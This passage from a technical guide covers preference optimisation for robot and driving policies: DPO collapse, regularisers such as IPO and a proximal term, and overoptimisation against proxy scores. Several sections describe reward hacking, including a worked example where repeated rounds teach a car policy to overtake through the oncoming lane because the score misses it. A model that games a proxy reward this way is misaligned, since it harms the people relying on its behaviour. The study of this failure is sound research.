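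*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it in language models using a single prompt and one-token answers. When the two answers were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the winner. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both winners and losers also dropped on test prompts, so the effect is not limited to the training pairs.

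A drop in the winning action's probability is not always a problem. If an emergency stop were the best action, the planner would have improved by shifting probability from the winner to the stop, but the pair contains no evidence about whether it was.

### Overshooting the winner

The same thing happens with a Gaussian policy, whose loss keeps falling after the mean has passed the winner. With $\mu$ for the policy's mean, $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference mean and $s$ for the fixed standard deviation, the margin between the two implicit rewards is

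$$m=\frac{\beta\,(\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})(a_w-a_l)}{s^2}$$

Suppose a gripper should move 1 cm sideways to line up with a cup. The winning action moves it 1 cm and the losing action leaves it in place. The reference mean is 0.2 cm, $s$ is 0.5 cm and beta is 0.1, so the margin is $0.4(\mu-0.2)$. If the 1 cm movement wins 90% of the comparisons, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=0.9$. This requires a margin of 2.2, which puts the mean at 5.7 cm.

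| Mean | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Fitted preference for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.0 cm | 1.3 | −1.9 | 58% |
| 1.8 cm | 0 | −6.4 | 65% |
| 5.7 cm | −42.8 | −64.7 | 90% |

When the mean is exactly on the winner, the fitted preference is only 58%, so training continues. Once the mean passes the winner, the winner pulls it back, but the loser pushes it away slightly harder. When the mean is at 5.7 cm, the pull is proportional to 4.7 and the push to 5.7. The difference is 1, the distance between the two actions, wherever the mean is.

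This happens because the implicit reward is linear in the action $a$. It equals $\beta(\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})a/s^2$ plus a constant, so a policy of this kind can represent "further right is better" but not "1 cm is best". If the true reward is $-2.2(a-1)^2$, which gives the 1 cm movement its 90% win rate, then maximising it with the KL penalty, using the same Gaussian policy and the same beta, puts the mean at 0.93 cm.

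### When other pairs stop the drift

Pairs on the other side of the optimum can prevent the overshoot. Suppose that 1 cm is preferred to 0 cm in some pairs and to 2 cm in the rest, with no labelling errors. The two kinds of pair push the policy's mean in opposite directions, so the loss has a minimum at a finite mean, whose position depends on how common each kind is.

| Share of pairs with the loser at 0 | Final mean |
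|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 cm |
| 58% | 1.0 cm |
| 70% | 2.3 cm |
| 90% | 5.7 cm |

Equal numbers cancel exactly and leave the policy unchanged. Only a share of about 58% gives the right answer, and that share depends on the reference mean, the standard deviation and beta.

With several action dimensions, the loss has a finite minimum if every direction of movement that agrees with one pair contradicts another. This condition is hard to meet for long actions. For an action chunk of 1,000 numbers, even 1,000 pairs for the same state can fail to meet it, provided that the differences between the two actions in each pair are linearly independent. In practice there may be only one pair per state, so the network has to rely on pairs from similar states to limit the drift.

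Sampling new candidates from the current policy also helps. If the gripper's mean has reached 3 cm, most new samples land between 2 and 4 cm, and the better sample in each pair is usually the one closer to 1 cm. Training on these pairs therefore moves the mean back towards 1 cm, while the old pairs would keep pushing it away.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse how the balance between good and bad actions affects a policy that reuses old data. Let $\rho$ be the total weight of the bad actions divided by that of the good ones. For a Gaussian policy with fixed width, a $\rho$ below 1 gives a stable mean at

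$$\mu^*=m_+ +\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+-m_-)$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the weighted averages of the good and bad actions. With good actions at 1 cm and bad ones at 0, the mean settles at 2 cm if $\rho$ is 0.5 and at 10 cm if it is 0.9. At $\rho=1$ it drifts indefinitely. DPO gives the winner and loser of each pair equal weight, which corresponds to $\rho=1$, although both weights shrink as the margin grows.

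Some push away from bad actions is useful. In a simulated task where the best action lay beyond the good examples, Huo and colleagues found that a moderate push worked better than training on good actions alone, but a strong push caused collapse. Removing the push from distant bad actions prevented the collapse, but removing it from nearby ones did not. Their method therefore gives a bad action less weight as it becomes less likely under the current policy.

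They also trained a small language model to solve arithmetic puzzles, reusing a fixed set of answers that a program had marked right or wrong. After DPO, only 66% of the model's answers were valid expressions, compared with at least 99% for three methods that control the negative updates differently. Its most probable answer was correct for 2.3% of the puzzles, compared with 6.8% to 7.6% for the other methods. Since a program marked the answers, labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

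### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The gripper example is a case of a more general result. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO chooses, from all the implicit rewards $r$ that the policy can represent, the one that minimises

$$\sum_{s,a,a'} n_{s,a,a'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{s,a,a'}\,\big\|\,p^{\,r}_{s,a,a'}\big)$$

Here $n_{s,a,a'}$ is the number of times the data compare actions $a$ and $a'$ in situation $s$, $p^*$ is the true preference and $p^{\,r}$ is the fitted one. If the policy can represent the true reward, every term can be zero at once, so the counts don't matter as long as the data include enough different pairs. If it can't, the policy has to fit some comparisons badly, and the counts determine which ones.

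Their earlier example with three actions shows how large the effect is. The policy has a single parameter, and any change that makes the first action more likely makes the second, the best action, less likely. The next table gives the result of fully minimising the loss at a beta of 2, with unlimited labels that follow the true rewards. Pairs that do not compare the first action with the third are split equally between first versus second and second versus third.

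| Share of pairs comparing the first action with the third | Probability of the best action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 41% | 2.08 |
| 65% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 28% | 1.95 |
| 100% | 19% | 1.88 |

The policy starts with an expected reward of 2.00, so DPO lowers it when more than about 65% of the pairs compare the first action with the third. Maximising the reward directly, with the same KL penalty and single parameter, raises it to 2.13.

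An engineer who builds pairs from a score sets these counts, often without intending to. Drawing more candidates in difficult scenes or discarding near-ties changes how often each comparison occurs. This can change which policy minimises the loss, even though the labels remain correct.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to each candidate's implicit reward. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty stops them from absorbing the rest. When the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on general preference data, its accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. They have not tested AuxDPO on a policy that controls a robot or a car.

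### Labels that never disagree

If one action in the pair wins 90% of the time, the gripper policy's mean action stays finite. If a deterministic score labels the pair, the same action always wins, so the fitted preference keeps rising towards 100%. Each increase, such as from 99% to 99.9%, moves the mean further.

| Fitted preference | Mean with beta 0.1 | Mean with beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 cm | 0.7 cm |
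| 99% | 11.7 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 99.9% | 17.5 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 99.99% | 23.2 cm | 2.5 cm |

A larger beta only slows the drift, so the learning rate and the number of steps decide how far the policy moves.

Labels can also agree by chance. If the better action wins 80% of comparisons, three labels for a pair will all favour it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that classic RLHF is less prone to this problem because engineers regularise the separate reward model, so it never fits an infinite reward gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise notes that DPO loses this regularisation when it removes the reward model.

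The alternative from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. With Bradley-Terry labels, DPO in effect maximises the average log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the average probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy can therefore change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. For pairs, this leads to the loss

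$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises if the gap grows beyond that. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target gap is 5 and the gripper's mean settles at 1.45 cm, even if the labels always agree.

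### FlowPRO

Wu and colleagues observed the collapse on a real robot and tested two ways to prevent it. Their policy uses flow matching, so they use prediction errors in place of log-probabilities, with beta set to 3.5.

The pairs come from the operators' corrections. After rewinding the robot, the operator views the camera image from that earlier moment in a headset, puts the objects back in place, and then demonstrates the correct movement. The robot's failed segment is the loser and the demonstration is the winner.

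Most states in the failed segment have no demonstrated action. For these, the software constructs a 50-step winner that follows a smooth curve to the nearest part of the correction and then continues along it. For states from the correction and the original demonstrations, the winner and loser are the same action.

The team compared five losses on a task where the robot inserts two cosmetic containers into a holder. They trained the policy on one round of 40 corrections, mixed with the original demonstrations. Each result comes from 100 attempts. In the unfamiliar condition, the objects started in areas that the original demonstrations never covered.

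| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO with the proximal regulariser | 88% | 81% |
| Full method, with both | 94% | 91% |

During plain DPO, the winner's implicit reward fell to around −100 while the margin over the loser stayed positive, so both actions had become much less likely than under the reference policy. A proxy score cannot have caused this, because a person supplied the corrections. Bad winners are also an unlikely cause, since imitating the same winners gave 90%.

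The original demonstrations also had no effect on plain DPO in this comparison, because the gradients cancel when the winner and loser are the same action. The supervised term and the regulariser both use those examples. Part of the difference between plain DPO's 13% and the other results may therefore come from training on the original task, rather than from how the losses treat pairs of different actions.

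The proximal regulariser comes from Guo and colleagues, who show that the DPO loss over all possible pairs can be split into a part that depends on the labels and a part that only keeps the policy near the reference. Computed over all pairs, the second part is zero only if the policy is identical to the reference. Ordinary DPO computes it on just the labelled pairs, where it again depends only on the gap.

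To restore the missing part cheaply, Guo and colleagues treat all unlabelled outputs as one combined candidate and add a tie between it and each labelled output. Wu and colleagues note that with continuous actions this combined candidate always has a probability of 1, so its implicit reward is zero. For each labelled action $a$ with implicit reward $\hat r(a)$, the added term is

$$R(a)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(a))+\log\sigma(-\hat r(a))\big]$$

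Each regulariser is lowest at $\hat r(a)=0$ and rises in both directions. If the policy can set the two implicit rewards freely, the DPO loss plus both regularisers is lowest with the winner at +0.76 and the loser at −0.76. The fitted preference then stops at 82%, even if the labels are fully consistent. The full method adds a third of this combined loss to the supervised error on the winner.

In the ablation, the supervised term kept the winner likely but did not limit the loser, whose implicit reward kept falling. DPO with this term scored 3 and 5 points lower than the supervised term alone, though these differences could be chance. The pairs clearly helped only after the team also added the regulariser, and mainly in unfamiliar positions, where success was 16 points higher than with supervised training alone (standard error about 5 points).

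After three rounds on four tasks with two base models, the full method succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts. Imitating the corrections with the same mixture of data, but without the rejected actions, gave success rates 4 to 9 percentage points lower. The rejected actions therefore contain useful information if the loss limits how strongly the policy moves away from them.

### Choosing a remedy

The next table compares the remedies on the gripper example. It uses the single pair of 1 cm and 0, with the same action always labelled as preferred and a beta of 0.1.

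| Loss | Final mean |
|---|---|
| DPO | No limit |
| DPO with a supervised term, weight 1 | 1.04 cm |
| DPO with a supervised term, weight 0.1 | 1.38 cm |
| DPO with the proximal regulariser | 1.9 cm |
| IPO, $\tau=0.1$ | 1.45 cm |
| IPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 12.7 cm |

The supervised term keeps the policy closest to the winner, which is an advantage when the winner is a human correction. When a proxy score picks the winner, that action may only be the better of two poor candidates, or the score may have overrated it. The supervised term then trains the policy to copy that action. It is safer to apply this term to trusted demonstrations and use the scored pairs only for comparison.

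The proximal regulariser doesn't depend on the winner being good, so it suits scored candidates better. But it only limits the probabilities of the labelled actions. When actions are continuous, probability can still move between unlabelled ones, limited only by the network's tendency to give similar actions similar probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that their version kept a language model's answers at a steady length on a dialogue dataset, while answers from a model trained with DPO grew much longer and won fewer comparisons.

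IPO is the simplest change because it only replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared one. It limits the gap between the two actions but not their absolute probabilities, so both can still fall. The fixed margin can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the loser above the winner. If the loser is 99 times as likely as the winner under the reference policy and $\tau$ is 0.2, it is still about eight times as likely at zero loss.

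In the language-model comparison by Gopalan and colleagues, IPO reached 31.7% on the knowledge questions. DPOP, a version of DPO that penalises any fall in the winner's probability below its reference value, reached 32.6%. Both did better than DPO but worse than AuxDPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) uses a penalty similar to DPOP's when training search agents with GRPO. The penalty applies only when the total likelihood of an action falls, so the agent can still rephrase the action.

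Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that neither DPO nor IPO can preserve a good policy. Training starts with a log-ratio difference of zero, and moving away from zero almost always lowers both losses. Suppose that a robot grasps cups by the handle 80% of the time, and that people prefer this grasp in 80% of comparisons. If the goal is to match these preferences, the robot's policy needs no change. DPO with $\beta = 1$ still raises the share of handle grasps to 94%, and IPO with $\tau = 1$ raises it to 84%. A supervised term on the handle grasps would raise it further, while the proximal regulariser would only reduce the change. Where the reference policy already behaves well, it may be better to leave out the pairs and train only on samples from that policy.

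## When training on a proxy raises the score and lowers quality

A stable loss does not correct errors in the labels, so a policy trained on pairs labelled with a proxy score can earn higher scores and still get worse at the real task. In this failure, called overoptimisation, performance on the real task usually improves at first as the policy moves away from its reference and then declines, while the proxy score may keep rising.

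### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. To track the goal cheaply, they let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team used those labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then trained policies against each proxy by reinforcement learning and recorded both scores. The large model's score followed the curve

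$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the change in quality since the start of training. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises early on, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors hold it back. The curve is infinitely steep at $d=0$, so it cannot be right for the first small steps.

The slope of the curve is $a-b-b\log d$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

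$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, quality peaks at $d=e^{1.5}=4.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20. The last column of the table assumes that the proxy score grows in proportion to $d$, which Gao and colleagues found to be roughly true at large distances.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Change in quality | Change in proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
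| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 10.0 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 | 14.1 |

Quality stays within 5% of its peak from a KL of about 10 to about 35, so an engineer does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. By a KL of 148, quality has fallen back to its starting level, although the proxy score is 2.7 times as high as it was when quality peaked.

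Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within that data but not outside it. Random noise in the proxy would not cause the decline. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any rise in the proxy is real, so a higher proxy score still means a better policy.

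In DPO, the policy's implicit reward takes the place of the reward model. It can differ from the score used to label the pairs, because training fits it to a limited number of them. The score can also differ from the goal. Training on more pairs reduces only the first of these differences.

### The same curve under DPO

In a 2024 study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a hinge loss. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When beta was small, many of the largest model's runs did best after training on only a quarter of the pairs. People had labelled these pairs, so the decline did not require labels from an automatic score.

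The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao's formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was a useful guide to the win rate. DPO has a known tendency to make summaries longer, and when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to correct this, the win-rate curve changed but still turned down.

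### A test on simulated traffic

*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) provides the most direct test outside language. Its model has one million parameters and uses one second of recorded motion to simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds. The model represents each movement as a token, so its log-probabilities can be computed exactly. A benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo scores realism by how probable the recorded scene is under 32 of the model's simulations.

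Human labelling would have been slow. In a small trial, people needed 0.7 seconds to rank a pair of simulations with one road user and 42 seconds to rank a pair with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that labelling their dataset would take one person 633 days.

They used the recordings instead. For each training scene, they sampled 64 simulations from the reference policy and measured how far each was from what really happened. They made 16 pairs per scene, with the 16 nearest simulations as winners and the 16 farthest as losers. The loss was the version of contrastive preference learning that has a reference policy.

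Tian and Goel compared two ways of measuring the distance between simulated and recorded driving. Displacement is the average gap between simulated and recorded positions at the same moments. The alternative describes each road user at each moment by five weighted features: collisions (weight 10), distance to the road edge (5), clearance from others (2), control effort (1) and speed (1). A technique called optimal transport then matches moments in the simulation with moments in the recording to minimise the total difference. Unlike displacement, this measure barely penalises a car that brakes in the same way as in the recording but a second late.

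| Training | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map compliance | Displacement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.721 | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by displacement | 0.714 | 0.393 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 1.379 |
| Pairs ranked by the five features | 0.739 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 1.413 |
| Imitating the 32 nearest by displacement | 0.715 | 0.406 | 0.773 | 0.816 | 1.392 |
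| Imitating the 32 nearest by the five features | 0.723 | 0.410 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 1.428 |

Training on displacement improved displacement from 1.398 to 1.379 but lowered realism from 0.721 to 0.714, mostly because the motion itself became less realistic. Training on the five features raised realism to 0.739, mostly through better map compliance, but made displacement worse. The losing simulations also mattered, since only imitating the simulations nearest by the five features barely raised realism and made bad simulations more likely as well as good ones.

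The realism benchmark describes road users with the same features that Tian and Goel used for labelling, so the winning label had an advantage in this test. The differences are also small, and the paper does not report how much they vary between training runs. The result is good evidence that a plausible score can improve while another measure of quality falls, but weaker evidence that people would find the new traffic more realistic.

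Tian and Goel had already found signs of the problem in a check that needed no training. They drew 128 simulations per scene from the reference policy, ranked them by distance, and measured the realism of successive groups of 32. Realism improved as displacement fell, but below a certain displacement, further reductions made little difference. The five-feature distance tracked realism over a wider range.

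### Partial scores and poor pairs

Tian and Goel also trained on distances that used only some of the features.

| Features in the distance | Realism | Interaction | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 0.724 | 0.788 | 1.527 |
| Progress only | 0.710 | 0.760 | 1.483 |
| Comfort only | 0.705 | 0.744 | 1.581 |
| All five | 0.739 | 0.786 | 1.413 |

Training on the progress or comfort score alone made the simulated road users collide more often and lowered realism below the reference policy's 0.721. Training on the collision score alone gave a slight improvement. Tian and Goel suspect that the reference policy already behaved reasonably well but did too little to avoid collisions. If so, a narrow score can help when it measures the policy's main weakness and do harm when it measures something the policy already does well.

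Another experiment used the same number of pairs but always made the recording the winner and the model's own sample the loser. Realism was 0.720, no better than before training, and displacement rose to 1.539. The trained policy distinguished good simulations from bad ones, as ranked by the five features, only 52% of the time, compared with 84% after training on ranked samples. The reference policy had learned from the recordings, so it already gave them a much higher probability than its own samples. Training made the recordings even more probable and left the order of the samples almost unchanged.

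Such pairs can also teach the wrong distinction, as differences in format do for software agents. Tian and Goel trained a separate classifier to tell recordings from simulations, and it relied heavily on smoothness. It gave a jagged but humanlike simulation a 0.19 probability of being the preferred one, but gave 0.88 to a smooth simulation with vehicles stuck on the road.

The number of pairs also mattered. With an average of half a pair per training scene, the policy became less realistic as it moved away from the reference. With more pairs, the policy did better at the same KL divergence, although moving too far still lowered realism eventually. Tian and Goel call this overoptimisation of an incomplete signal. All these runs used the same score, so what it fails to measure cannot explain why the small datasets did worse. The policy probably learned chance features of the few pairs it had.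 If each run had the same number of training steps, training on the small datasets also repeated each pair more often.

### How far the data can support a move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a formula for the relation between data and distance. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $s$ the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the average gain is at most

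$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p=0.01$ and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so this limit stops rising once $K$ reaches 5.3. With 100,000 comparisons, it stops rising when $K$ reaches 7.6. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful range of KL by only about 2.3 and raises the largest possible gain by 20%.

The team tested the prediction with language models, training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well as the square root, at 99.0%.

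An engineer cannot take a KL limit for DPO from these numbers, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than selection for the same improvement. Picking the best of 8,192 answers, for example, corresponds to a KL of only 8. In the September 2026 experiments, the model that labelled the pairs also measured true quality, so more labels brought the proxy closer to the goal, whereas more pairs with PDMS labels only bring the policy closer to PDMS.

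### Why old pairs lose their restraint

DPO's loss also restrains the policy less as training goes on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain this by expanding the loss around its starting point. If $\rho$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, then

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\;\approx\;\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

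The middle term raises the winner relative to the loser, and the squared term limits the gap between them. When both candidates come from the current policy, the squared term's average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. With stored candidates from the reference policy, this is true only near the start of training. Later, the squared term still acts on the stored candidates, but probability can drift to behaviour that no pair contains. In an example with four actions, the two gradients agreed at a large beta and could oppose each other at a small beta.

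Sampling new candidates restores the restraint, at the cost of scoring them. Nguyen and colleagues instead keep the old pairs and multiply each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

with a cap on large values. Pairs that the current policy would rarely produce then count for little. This reduced overoptimisation in language models, especially at a small beta. It may suit long robot trajectories less well. If two attempts have 350 tokens each and every token has become 1% less likely, the weight is $e^{-7}$, or 0.0009, and the pair has almost no effect.

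### What repeated rounds change

Many teams sample new candidates for each round of DPO so that the pairs reflect what the policy currently produces, and they often use the latest policy as the next reference. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updating the reference but reusing the old pairs gave worse results than updating the reference and generating new answers.

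But the same score then labels candidates from a policy that this score has already shaped. If every round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the next reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $R$ is now the proxy score. Three rounds at a beta of 0.3 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at 0.1.

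Suppose a car is behind a slow vehicle just before a bend. Hanging far back has a proxy score of 0.8 and a true quality of 0.6. Following at a sensible distance scores 0.9 on both. Overtaking through the oncoming lane has a proxy score of 1, because the score does not measure driving direction, and a true quality of 0. The DPO parameter beta is 0.1.

| Rounds | Hangs back | Follows sensibly | Overtakes | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
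|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 9.8% | 84.5% | 5.7% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 66.1% | 32.8% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 42.5% | 57.3% | 0.96 | 0.38 |

In the first three rounds, training mainly replaces hanging back with sensible following, and the car drives better. The flaw is present from the start but has little effect while overtaking is rare. After six rounds, more than half of the new candidates are overtakes, and the labels still don't penalise them.

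If the engineer kept the original policy as the reference, the optimum would stay at the values in the row for one round, no matter how many more rounds followed. This assumes that labels are drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the score difference. If the labels always favoured the higher score, there would be no finite optimum.

Random labelling errors can also build up across rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a small language model for three rounds, each time using the previous policy as the reference. With clean labels, its win rate against the starting model rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%. When they reversed 10% of the labels, it rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%. They then built each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far. The third-round win rate reached 68.4% with 10% of the labels reversed and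 70.8% with clean labels, so averaging helps even without the added errors.

### When each round adds new information

Repeated rounds have a better record when each one brings new evidence about the goal. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to this case. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and each begins with a newly trained reward model, the total gain is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

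In the earlier example, three rounds would move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 13.4 and triple the gain at the peak. The extra term comes from replacing the proxy, so an engineer who reuses a fixed score cannot expect it.

Results in practice have been worse than the formula suggests. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a small language model, using a larger reward model instead of people to provide the labels. In each round, they collected new labels and trained a new proxy. The gap between proxy and true quality shrank, but gains flattened after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. In its comparisons of preference-based methods, *PrefPI* (2026) also updates the learned reward in every round, because a reward model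 fitted to the first policy's trajectories may fail on later ones.

In driving, *TakeAD* (2025) gets its new information from an expert driver program with full knowledge of the simulated scene. The expert takes over when it predicts a collision or when the planner's steering differs greatly from its own. *TakeAD* collected between 5,799 and 8,596 samples in each of five rounds. It first trained the planner to imitate the expert, then trained it on pairs with the expert's action as the winner and the planner's most probable action as the loser. Success on 220 test routes rose from 25% to 41%, though an unknown part of this gain came from imitation. The loss has no reference policy, but a pair has no effect once the expert's action is the planner's most probable action.

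Labels sometimes go out of date as training proceeds. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains one policy to create dangerous traffic and another to drive through it. Which scenario is harder depends on the current driving policy, so the method keeps generating and labelling new pairs, but the labels still come from a proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

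Repeated training does not always lower quality. The study of sampling quality found no consistent decline on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends a small number of rounds, usually fewer than ten, because this is less prone to exploiting the reward than scoring new answers continuously during training.

### Beta, early stopping and the reference policy

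In the overtaking example, a single round with a smaller beta gives the same results as repeated rounds. A beta of 0.033 reproduces the row for three rounds, and 0.017 reproduces the row for six. Beta therefore controls how far training moves the policy, but not which behaviour the score rewards.

Experiments with reinforcement learning support this. Gao and colleagues found that runs with different KL penalties had about the same true quality at the same KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that the penalty slowed the training of image generators, but that images with equal rewards had similar flaws with or without it.

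A large beta keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference limits how good the result can be. A robot that drops most cups has to change a great deal, and a beta large enough to stop it from exploiting every flaw in the score would also prevent most of the learning. In DPO, beta is a less dependable limit on how far the policy moves, because consistent labels and stored pairs both weaken it.

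Early stopping is easier to adjust, since an engineer can save the policy at intervals and choose a version afterwards. The results on summarisation suggest saving several versions within the first epoch instead of one at the end. The engineer needs to choose between them using a different measure from the one used to label the pairs, because the proxy score may rise throughout training and the training loss is a poor guide to quality. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) notes that stopping early can also miss useful improvements. Gao's curve is flat near its peak, so stopping slightly too early or too late loses little quality.

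Replacing the reference with the latest policy makes sense only when the starting policy is weak and there is good reason to trust the labels, because it removes the only fixed limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original policy and keeping only the accumulated labels. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version seldom recovered, even with a better reward model, so after a bad round, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than training further.

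## Testing the policy and deciding whether to use pairs at all

The proxy score and the training loss can both improve while the policy gets worse, so an engineer needs other checks. It helps to run them in the order of the work, because finding a labelling error before training takes a few hours, while finding it afterwards means a whole training run has been wasted.

### Before training: audit the labels

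The most useful check is to have people compare a sample of the pairs. They should see the two candidates in random order and without the score's label. Suppose that they judge 200 random pairs, each from a different scene, and disagree with the label in 30. The estimated disagreement rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.15\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.85}{200}}=0.15\pm0.05$$

or about 10% to 20%. Four times as many pairs would halve the width of this interval. Pairs from the same scene often share an error, so taking several from each would make the interval look narrower than it really is.

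People also make mistakes. If two people who judge the same pairs disagree with each other 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, each is wrong in about 5% of pairs. With $e$ for a person's error rate and $s$ for the score's, the expected disagreement between a person and the score is

$$s(1-e)+e(1-s)$$

Setting this to 15% gives the score an error rate of about 11%.

The reasons for the disagreements matter more than the rate. If the 30 disagreements mostly involve candidates with nearly equal scores, the errors are probably random, and a minimum gap or softer labels will help. But suppose 12 of the 200 pairs include overtaking through the oncoming lane, and in 11 of them people reject the manoeuvre even though it scores higher. Then the score fails to measure something important, though the overall disagreement rate could still be 15%.

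A random sample can also miss a rare flaw. If 1% of the labels share a flaw, a sample of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of including none of them. A second sample of the highest-scoring winners is therefore worth judging, because such flaws are concentrated there. Judging 200 pairs takes less than two and a half hours, even at the 42 seconds per pair that Tian and Goel measured for crowded traffic scenes.

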